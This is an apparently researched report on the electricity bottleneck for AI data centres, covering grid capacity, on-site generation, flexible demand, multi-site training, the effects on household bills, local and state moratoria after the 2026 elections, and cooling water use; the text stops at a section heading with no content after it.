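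China is building generation much faster than the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported that generating capacity grew 14.6% in 2024, to about 3,350 GW. More than four fifths of the increase was solar and wind, so firm capacity grew more slowly than the total. But plants that burn coal, gas and other fuels added about 54 GW. At the 84% credit that PJM gives coal plants, that would count as 45 GW of firm capacity, three times SemiAnalysis's annual estimate for the United States. China's own demand is also rising quickly, so not all of this is available for data centres.

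### Whether power already delays AI sites

If grid power is already limiting AI, more data centres should be opening late. The research firm Sightline Climate predicted in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the year's projects would face delays, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes this as a global forecast. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, even though data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, and developers of another 10% quietly changed the opening date.

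Later reports made the claim sound more dramatic. Sightline counted about 12 GW of data centre capacity due in the United States in 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction. Wilkins, citing Bloomberg, wrote in *Cancel Culture* that about half of the American data centres due that year faced delays or cancellation. But a site without construction work may be late rather than cancelled, and Sightline's figures don't separate the two.

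Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline seems to rely on public announcements, many of which were never realistic. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its near-term forecast. It generally takes a project seriously once the developer has at least two of land, a power source and permits. Its satellite images also show the two largest cloud companies alone building more than the 5 GW that Sightline counted.

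Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other companies build and lease out. This suggests that delays had not surprised the firm, but it doesn't prove that the sites opened on time. A forecast that excludes doubtful projects will also show fewer delays, so both firms may well be right, Sightline about announced projects and SemiAnalysis about serious ones.

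Other predictions of widespread delay add little independent evidence. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that the firm Currence also expected 30% to 50% of large-scale capacity to be late. Currence's figures were 16 GW due in 2026, with 5 GW under construction and 11 GW not started. They match Sightline's so closely that they may come from the same data. An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers plan for. Her estimate is a judgement about optimistic schedules, which developers can miss for many reasons.

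The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues examine closely had varied causes. In New Jersey, the builder of a data centre for Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running by mid-December, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than planned. Permitting problems, bad weather and design changes delayed Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. Power was the main obstacle only for an Oracle campus in New Mexico, which SemiAnalysis now expects to open in 2029 instead of 2027. The delay there came from the lack of a pipeline to supply gas for on-site generation, not from a grid connection.

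AI data centres worldwide grew from about 30 GW to 46 GW in 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, which gives a rough check on what developers completed. The 16 GW increase is three times what Currence counted as under construction. Both the 30 GW and 46 GW figures are uncertain, but even if the increase were several gigawatts smaller, it would still exceed Currence's count. Delays are therefore unlikely to have cut the year's growth to a few gigawatts. The data can't show how many sites opened on time, or how much more developers would have built with unlimited power.

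Data centres that opened in 2026 are also a poor test of the current shortage. Their developers had usually secured power years earlier, when the grid had more spare capacity, or installed their own generators. PJM's shortfall begins in June 2027, and most of the gas plants that could relieve it are due after 2028. If a lack of firm capacity slows the growth of grid-connected AI sites, the effect should be clearest among those due between 2027 and 2030.

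## On-site power, flexible demand and training across several sites

While the grid is short of firm capacity, developers have three main ways to keep building. They can generate power on site, agree to use less during the few hours a year when the grid is under the most stress, or spread one training run over several smaller sites. On-site generation adds new power plants, while the other two options make better use of existing plants and wires.

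### Why developers accept dearer power

On-site power usually costs more than grid power because the site needs its own spare generators, whereas users of a grid share theirs. But electricity is a small part of what a frontier data centre costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. It assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a yearly average PUE of 1.14, and servers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average. The yearly electricity bill is then:

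1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 per kWh = $590 million

That is 7% of the total. The share stays small whether the owner replaces the chips after three years (4.5%) or after seven (about 8%).

A year's delay costs far more. If the chips are already installed but sit idle, the owner still pays up to $7.9 billion in other costs, enough to buy 13 years of electricity. If the developer hasn't bought the chips yet, it avoids most of those costs but loses a year's profit. In the SemiAnalysis report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, at gross margins above 90%. That revenue figure is probably too high for an average site, because SemiAnalysis gave a figure in the tens of billions three months earlier, and computing used for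 research brings in no direct revenue.

On-site power pays off even at much lower revenues. Suppose it costs twice as much as grid power for five years, which adds $3 billion in total. One extra year of operation covers this if revenue exceeds the site's yearly costs by $3 billion, which requires revenue of about $11.5 billion. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because a delayed site can still earn part of the money later.

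The power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost, and argues that paying double for it could easily be worthwhile if the power came sooner.

### Engines, turbines, fuel cells and solar panels

On-site generators can supply a data centre until its grid connection is ready, or replace the connection altogether. xAI used turbines as a temporary supply for Colossus 1 in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid. Texas rules that took effect in July 2026 also allow a data centre to combine new on-site generators with a limited grid connection. For example, a 1,000 MW data centre could connect on condition that it never drew more than 100 MW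 from the grid.

The table compares the main types of equipment, based on the account by Holbrook and colleagues.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 400 MW | Efficient when paired with a steam turbine | Delivery slots only after 2030 |
| Turbine based on a jet engine | 30–115 MW | Can change its output within 5–8 minutes | Some models need water to control emissions |
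| Gas engine | 0.5–20 MW | Many manufacturers | Installation needs scarce electricians |
| Fuel cell | Small modules | Little air pollution | Unproven at multi-gigawatt scale |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any size | No fuel, pipeline or air permit for combustion | Much land and storage |

Utilities also want gas turbines, so data centre developers have turned to engines. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. One engine maker, INNIO, plans to expand its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. But engines may not stay easy to get. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, already describes both engines and turbines as scarce.

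OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was about to open in September 2026 with more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can produce over 2.1 GW, of which the IT equipment needs 1.4 GW. The extra capacity powers cooling and other equipment, and allows some engines to be shut down for repairs.

Solar power with batteries has run a data centre only on a much smaller scale. Crusoe, a data centre company, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have operated one in Nevada since June 2025 with 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. At that rate, it would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with six hours for the average American grid connection.

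Small reactors will probably come too late to ease the shortages of the late 2020s, since the National Center for Energy Analytics expects new nuclear generation to take five to ten years (*The Rise of AI*). Data centres in orbit are unlikely to provide much computing before 2030, because the industry was only starting to consider them at the end of 2025, according to Parekh (2025) in *AI*.

### From orders to working plants

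Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators at AI data centres, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. But they expect only about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States to run on on-site power by the end of 2026.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 75 GW includes spare generators and power for cooling. The Shackelford campus has about 1.5 GW of generators for each gigawatt of IT power, and Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New mexico that is waiting for a gas pipeline, plans 1.9 GW for each. At those ratios, the orders could support 40 to 50 GW of IT power, around 15 times what is due to be running by the end of the year. Many of the orders are also too recent for the equipment to have arrived. In June, SemiAnalysis said that more than 40 GW of American data centres could have on-site power by 2028. Operating capacity would have to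 nearly quadruple every year to reach that level by the end of 2028.

Many projects never reach construction because the developer can't raise the money. A developer could once reserve a large grid connection for a few million dollars, whereas an off-grid plant needs billions. Lenders want a contract with a reliable customer. The customer wants a credible opening date, which the developer can't offer until it has paid deposits on the equipment. xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant, probably with its shareholders' money. Others buy power under long contracts from specialist companies such as VoltaGrid, which own and run the generators.

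Some buyers have ordered turbines without a data centre to power, hoping to use or sell them later. One buyer paid 16% above the original price to take over a delivery slot, or 46% above it including all costs. SemiAnalysis says it counts only orders for specific AI projects, which should exclude most of this speculation, but some of those projects will fail.

Air permits are another obstacle. A gas plant faces a full federal review, which can take years, if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant annually when running non-stop. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 250 MW plant would emit 241 tons, so a gigawatt plant would far exceed the threshold. The threshold is lower in places with poor air quality, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

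Developers choose locations partly for their permit rules. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but xAI put its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit, a decision now being challenged in federal court.

Project Jupiter shows how a permit can force a redesign. Its developer applied to build two gas plants and promised to keep each plant's emissions just below the 250-ton threshold. New Mexico's regulator said it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limits slightly, but after about 7,155 public comments it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. In August the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceedings.

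The fuel cells still need gas, which the pipeline company was due to start delivering to Project Jupiter in August 2026. The company now promises February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May. A pipeline that stays within Texas needs approval mainly from one state agency, and some developers there build their own. This is partly why Texas will probably have more on-site generation than any other state.

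Construction also needs skilled workers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States will be short of 288,000 workers for its data centre boom in 2027. Large gas plants with steam turbines need boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200 of them. Gas engines don't need boilermakers, but installing them takes electricians, who are also needed to build the data centre. Fuel cells need fewer scarce trades, an advantage that isn't reflected in their price.

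Once the plant is running, it has to handle sudden changes in demand. On a large grid, the heavy spinning parts of many power plants absorb these changes, but an off-grid site has to manage them alone. AI chips make this harder because thousands of them start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load.

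Developers have made on-site power easier by accepting more outages. Data centres traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI sites have no backup generators and now aim for 99%, which allows 88 hours without power a year. A lower target lets an off-grid site spend less on spare engines and turbines.

### Using less power when the grid is under stress

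A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hours, so some stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) cites the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, which generates only 2% of what it could in a year. A data centre could use this spare capacity if it reduced its demand whenever other users needed the plant. If it used no power at the peak, it would barely reduce the region's headroom.

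According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues (2025), at Duke University, estimated that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. All the world's AI data centres now need roughly 46 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations cites roughly 100 GW from the same study, which presumably requires more hours of cuts.

A national total doesn't account for the limits of local power lines. Oracle's Larry Ellison said OpenAI's site in Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight without further work on the grid. If a line is overloaded for much of the year, cutting demand for a few hours won't solve the problem.

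To reduce a data centre's demand on the grid, developers can pause a training run at a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and resume it later, according to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that a US government advisory board suggested sending some inference requests to regions with more available power. Data centres can also switch to batteries or backup generators, which keep the chips running.

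Short power cuts waste little of a site's yearly cost, although the usual objection to them is that idle chips are too expensive. A site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $1 million an hour, so shutting it down for 22 hours a year would waste $21 million, or 0.25% of the yearly cost. If the site earned $100 billion a year, it would lose about $250 million in revenue. Waiting one year for a grid connection loses as much computing time as 400 years of these cuts. The objection becomes stronger if the grid needs longer cuts. At 600 hours a year, the wasted chip time would cost about as much as all the site's electricity.

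Grid rules are a bigger obstacle to flexible demand than idle chips. Grid operators plan for data centres to draw full power when the grid is most strained, and CSIS's *Power Access for AI* finds that no framework yet rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. PJM wants to control flexible demand through its electricity market, as it does power plants, instead of relying on manual requests in emergencies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centres could free tens of gigawatts, but doubt that regulations and contracts will change quickly enough to matter soon.

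Texas has gone furthest in writing flexibility into its connection rules. A 150 MW site, for example, can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator reduce its demand to 100 MW when lines are overloaded. The restriction ends once new lines are ready. Texas regulators have also approved two data centres beside existing power plants. As a condition of approval, the data centres must use less power or switch to backup in an emergency so that the plants can supply the public grid within 30 minutes.

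In 2025, Colossus 1 drew grid power when demand was low and ran its own generators when demand peaked. EPRI has started a test programme for flexible data centres. Experience with individual sites is encouraging, but grid operators can't use it to predict how tens of gigawatts of data centres would behave in a winter storm lasting days.

### Splitting one training run among many sites

A model learns in many small steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of data and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors. Developers divide this work across sites using data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy.

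Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable would connect them. In about 100 days, the run would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

The main technical question is whether the sites can exchange gradients fast enough. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Making batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would help little, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, it can spend no more than 4.8 seconds on each step. Epoch AI allows the exchange of gradients to add 5%, or about 250 milliseconds, to each step.

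Distance accounts for little of that time. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so signals need 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network. The amount of data matters much more. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a connection carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second would send in about 190 milliseconds. Adding the signal delay brings the total to roughly 220 milliseconds. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 32 hours for every step.

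The required connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the sites, excluding chips. In the worst case, if all computing stopped while the sites exchanged data, the training run would take five days longer.

Companies have already tried distributed training on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. A network of 23 sites would have many more links that could fail, and the developer would need permits and workers in many places. New training methods might also need more communication between chips, which would favour a single campus. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to prefer large single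 sites and to spread training widely only for clusters of more than 10 GW.

The power supply in this design is less certain than the network. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could spare so much capacity, and uses them only to show where power might be available. The local grid would still need the plants at peak times, so the sites would have to use less power then. If a heatwave forced some sites to pause, the others would have to wait or continue with smaller batches.

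Multi-site training therefore removes the need to find 10 GW in one place, but the country still has to supply 10 GW in total. This makes it most useful for the largest runs and of little use for inference, which developers can already spread over many sites.

### How serious an obstacle is power?

In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The newsletter article presents their own views, which Epoch AI doesn't necessarily endorse. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post by fullmetalresearcher that draws on the article, emphasises gas, solar power and the willingness of companies that spend heavily on chips to pay extra for electricity.

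The cost figures strongly support the last point, and later events support the argument about gas. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, but less than a year later OpenAI was about to open one.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes the opposite view, calling electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. It judges each source of power by how soon it can supply a data centre. This focus on timing suggests the best reply to Ho and colleagues, that money can't immediately create more equipment. When one developer pays extra for an early turbine, another waits longer. Total supply grows only when manufacturers expand their factories, and the power plants still need permits, pipelines and workers.

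Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand. Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that if data centre companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of generation, the extra $100 billion would cover turbine makers' investment for 20 years at the current rate. Engine makers are already increasing production. But a factory that opens in 2029 can't relieve a shortage in 2027. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also describes a short-term power shortfall as likely.

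Some of the biggest buyers say power has held them back. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said his company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy, and MacroMicro reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella has similarly described a lack of sites with enough power and cooling for his company's chips. These executives know their own projects better than any outside analyst, but their companies also benefit if governments approve power plants faster, so their statements are not neutral evidence.

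Works in Progress agrees that the availability of electricity is the main bottleneck, but attributes this to the slow process for connecting data centres and power plants to the grid, not to a shortage of energy. On this view, Ho and colleagues can be right that America is able to supply the power at a price developers will pay, even if many sites still open late.

The optimists have some historical support, since the United States has met faster growth in electricity demand before, according to Axios (2026). But the grid was much smaller in the 1970s and 1980s, so the same percentage growth required fewer new power plants. The consultant Rob Gramlich told Axios that the amount of growth now expected may be unprecedented.

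A shortage of chips can also limit computing capacity. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) treats a country's computing capacity as the smaller of two amounts, the power available for chips and the power its chips could use. It concludes that America lacks power and China lacks chips. Its conclusion about America may not hold every year. While memory for AI chips remains scarce, extra power would add little computing at sites still waiting for chips.

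The case for optimism is also much weaker outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI data centres would take up about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

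## How electricity bills and local votes slow construction

Politics can also slow data centre construction. When data centres use more electricity, prices and grid costs may rise. Residents then object, officials restrict new sites, and electricity demand grows more slowly. Modellers call this a balancing loop because the initial change sets off effects that counteract it. There is US evidence for each step, but restrictions have so far delayed little of the capacity that developers were likely to build.

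### Do data centres raise household bills?

A household's electricity bill covers the wires that deliver power and the power itself, much of which utilities buy at wholesale prices. These prices rise with demand because grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as needed. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulates this process hour by hour, with and without data centres. It finds that data centres have already raised American wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. By 2028 the increase could reach 20% with moderate construction and 50% if developers build what they have proposed and use it heavily. The model leaves out extra power plants that investors might build in response to high prices.

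The effect of data centres on electricity prices varies a lot between places. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. They combined data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres with demand growth and infrastructure projects from 2020 to 2025 on four large grids, presumably those of California, Texas, New York and PJM. Feng and You estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas, but had no significant effect in New York. Wholesale prices make up 30% to 50% of a household bill, according to Arshad, so these increases would add roughly 5% to 10% to bills if utilities passed them on in full.

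Feng and You also compared who caused the cost of new transmission with who paid for it. Spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. They attribute $8.25 billion of the 2025 total to data centres, which paid $3.12 billion, or 38% of that amount. Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but paid more than $16 billion. Grid operators divide these costs mainly by past consumption, which doesn't include data centres that haven't opened yet.

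Data centres are only part of the reason households overpay. Households overpaid by more than $12 billion, while data centres underpaid by about $5 billion. If both figures refer to the same $34.2 billion, other businesses must have underpaid by more than data centres did.

A large new user can also lower everyone's rates. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million to the utility's annual costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $300 million, the average price rises to 10.8 cents.

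Data centres kept electricity rates lower than they would otherwise have been in the years before the AI boom strained the grid, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, an EPRI paper by Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026). They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, since developers may choose places where they expect cheap power. They therefore used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which helps predict where data centres went but should not directly affect electricity prices. The predictor is fairly weak, but a statistical test designed for weak predictors also rules out a price increase.

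This result is hard to apply today mainly because its data end in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity, as Latitude Media points out. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports on a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper, which found that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour at the 42 utilities studied, or $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That was about 4% of the total price increase over the period. The paper found this effect only for data centres that rent space to other businesses, with no discernible increase from those belonging to the big technology companies.

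Future increases could be much larger. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data centres, which total 38.9 GW. In the main case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for the same household. Wholesale prices account for 68% of this and transmission charges for the rest. If developers can build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents.

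Blocking data centres might save voters less on their bills than they hope. In the Texas model, a quarter of the announced capacity is enough to cause 60% of the wholesale price increase. If a utility builds lines and plants for data centres that never open, its remaining customers have to pay for them. In *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026), Watten says this could raise prices in a way that data centres had not before.

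### From bills to votes

Opposition to data centres can grow even where they have barely affected electricity prices, because voters react to the whole bill, whatever caused it. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy finds that American electricity prices rose faster than inflation in 2025 for a range of regional reasons, not only growing demand. But an organiser in Florida said in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors.

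Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) cites a poll in which support for having a data centre nearby fell from 43% to 21% in a year. People also object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland, so cheaper electricity would probably not win all of them over.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers count up to 46 measures.

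Many of these measures are narrower than bans, although some headlines called them all bans. The most common type caps a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW, and some limits last only 180 days. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports outright bans in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio. The difference between a cap and a ban hardly matters for frontier training, because a site with 1 GW of IT power draws 56 times as much as a 25 MW cap allows. A small inference site could still fit under the cap.

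State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, a principle called vested rights. The outcome of lawsuits over the new limits will probably depend on which projects qualify. Each measure also applies only within its own town or county. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans across the country, which have delayed only three developments totaling 2.3 GW.

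### Texas and the other states

State restrictions can affect much more capacity, especially in Texas, which has nearly 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. One of the state's two pauses began in August 2026, when its grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for large data centres while the state audits their plans. Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand* describes this as an attempt to find out which connection requests are real, after requests grew from 48 GW to more than 474 GW since 2023. The connection pause is still in force. The audit is due by 10 December, and state regulators meet a week later.

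The second pause began in September, when Texas's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres. It also affected sites with their own generators, which make up about half of the state's planned capacity. The regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). But Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor on 19 January, has promised a new moratorium until lawmakers pass protections for residents. The legislative session ends on 31 May.

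Hinojosa's moratorium would probably spare projects that already have permits. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* (Zeitlin) quotes an investor who pointed to an interview in which Hinojosa said so. Texas has about 25 GW of data centres under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits. A further 90 GW is at an earlier stage and more exposed to a moratorium.

The Texas backlash could also make electricity more expensive. HPPR's *Industry warns of blackouts, economic woes if Texas overreacts to data center* (2026) reports that dozens of legislators and state officials want to scrap new high-voltage lines across West Texas, which ERCOT says the region needs to avoid blackouts and higher prices. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, new transmission cuts the yearly investment needed to serve the announced data centres by 73% if gas plants can expand only at existing sites.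 If the state blocked the lines but let many of the data centres open, residents' bills could rise further, which could increase opposition.

Elsewhere, most of the promised restrictions are not yet law. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants a moratorium until data centres pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy, but she hasn't said whether she would order it herself, and Republicans still control the state's legislature. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new data-centre construction.

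### Making developers pay

Officials can instead try to keep data centres from raising other people's bills, so that residents have less reason to object in the first place.

One way to protect households from higher bills is to require developers to supply their own power. Farm and Dairy's *Pa. statewide energy regulator warns of power outages due to data centers* reports that Pennsylvania's governor ordered the state in August to consider permits only for data centres that meet his standards, which include bringing their own power. Arshad also names Delaware, which acted the same month, among the states with such requirements. These rules protect households only partly, because bills rise in the Texas simulation even with gas plants beside the data centres. The rules also increase demand for turbines and engines, which are already scarce.

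Another way is to make developers commit money before utilities build anything. In Virginia, developers that sign a contract from January onwards will have to commit for 14 years and may have to post as much as $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, or $2.1 billion for a 1.4 GW data centre. A frontier developer can probably afford this, since the site costs tens of billions, but a speculator without a customer may not be able to. After the utility Exelon began requiring collateral, its estimate of likely data centre demand fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* (2026).

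The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In July 2026 the White House widened its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which large data centre operators are expected to fund the generation and grid equipment they need. A House committee also voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay, but not to adopt any (HEC Paris, 2026).

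### How much construction is at risk?

The research firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned American capacity faces new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Other estimates are far lower, largely because they measure something else. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, quotes one of 13 GW from Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research.

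| Estimate | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Orennia | Planned US capacity facing new risk | 191 GW |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose governors back a pause | 159 GW |
| GLJ Research | Texas capacity immediately exposed to a moratorium | 13 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity delayed if a new Texas permit pause lasts until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| Tom's Hardware | Capacity already delayed by local bans | 2.3 GW |

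Developers would never have built much of the capacity at risk anyway. Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030 to open in those years, and says that just 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. A pause also delays projects without necessarily cancelling them. If the pauses lasted another year, Rystad expects that the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less, and that most of the missing capacity would open during 2030. Slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028, much more than the pauses do.

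The projects already under construction will take years to build. Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch* cites an estimate of 86 GW under construction nationwide, more than the 62.7 GW that was operating before the election, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). Restrictions on new approvals would therefore mostly affect sites due near the end of the decade.

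These forecasts assume that the pauses stay temporary and don't affect approved projects. A governor who stopped work on sites under construction would cause much greater losses. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Doan and colleagues, warns that even a few lost months in Texas could noticeably change the national total.

### Fewer data centres, or data centres elsewhere?

Some blocked projects will move. Johnson expects Texas projects without power or permits to go to Louisiana, Oklahoma "or nowhere". Nieboer expects developers to apply for more sites because they can't tell which will be approved, so the queue of planned data centres could grow even as building gets harder. Developers have good reason to secure alternatives early, since Nieboer estimates that a year's delay costs less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million once the chips are installed.

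Local restrictions reduce the world's computing capacity when sites with power are scarcer than chips. While a memory shortage limits the supply of AI chips, a chip that can't go to Texas can go to another site that has power, and the world's capacity barely changes. If chip production grows faster than the number of sites with power, each blocked site leaves some chips with nowhere to run. The memory shortage will probably last through 2027, so restrictions are more likely to reduce total capacity after that.

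Investors seem to have expected some construction to be lost, not just moved elsewhere. Shares in the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by as much as 4% after the election, and moving projects would hardly affect their sales. The evidence is weak, because American stock futures fell too.

Some projects could move abroad, but few countries could host all the capacity being built in Texas. By Epoch AI's figures, the 25 GW under construction there would need more than 40% of France's generating capacity. Developers would also need new permits and grid connections, which could delay projects by years even if the move succeeded.

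## Cooling water and its exchange for electricity

A site with 1 GW of IT power gives off about 1 GW of heat, and evaporating water removes that heat with little electricity. Each kilogram of water, about one litre, absorbs roughly 2.4 megajoules (MJ) as it evaporates. If evaporation did all the work, the site would need:

1,000 MJ per second ÷ 2.4 MJ per kg × 86,400 seconds = 36 million kg a day

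That is 36 million litres (9.5 million US gallons), or 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing. This is close to the 2024 average of 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour at one large operator's evaporatively cooled sites, cited in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

A site has to take in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. Data centres evaporate about three quarters of the water they take in, which would put the daily intake at 12.7 million gallons.

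Real allocations are somewhat smaller. Meta's 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, has a contract for up to 8 million gallons a day, enough for evaporation to remove about 63% of its heat. Microsoft's campus in Leesburg, Virginia, which Han and colleagues estimate at 126 MW of IT power, has 1.23 million gallons a day, enough to remove about 77% of its heat. These are limits for the day of highest use, and average use is much lower. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 data centres, mostly Google's and Microsoft's. Averaged over the year, the median site took in 121,000 gallons a day and the largest took in 3.9 million.

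### How the heat gets outdoors

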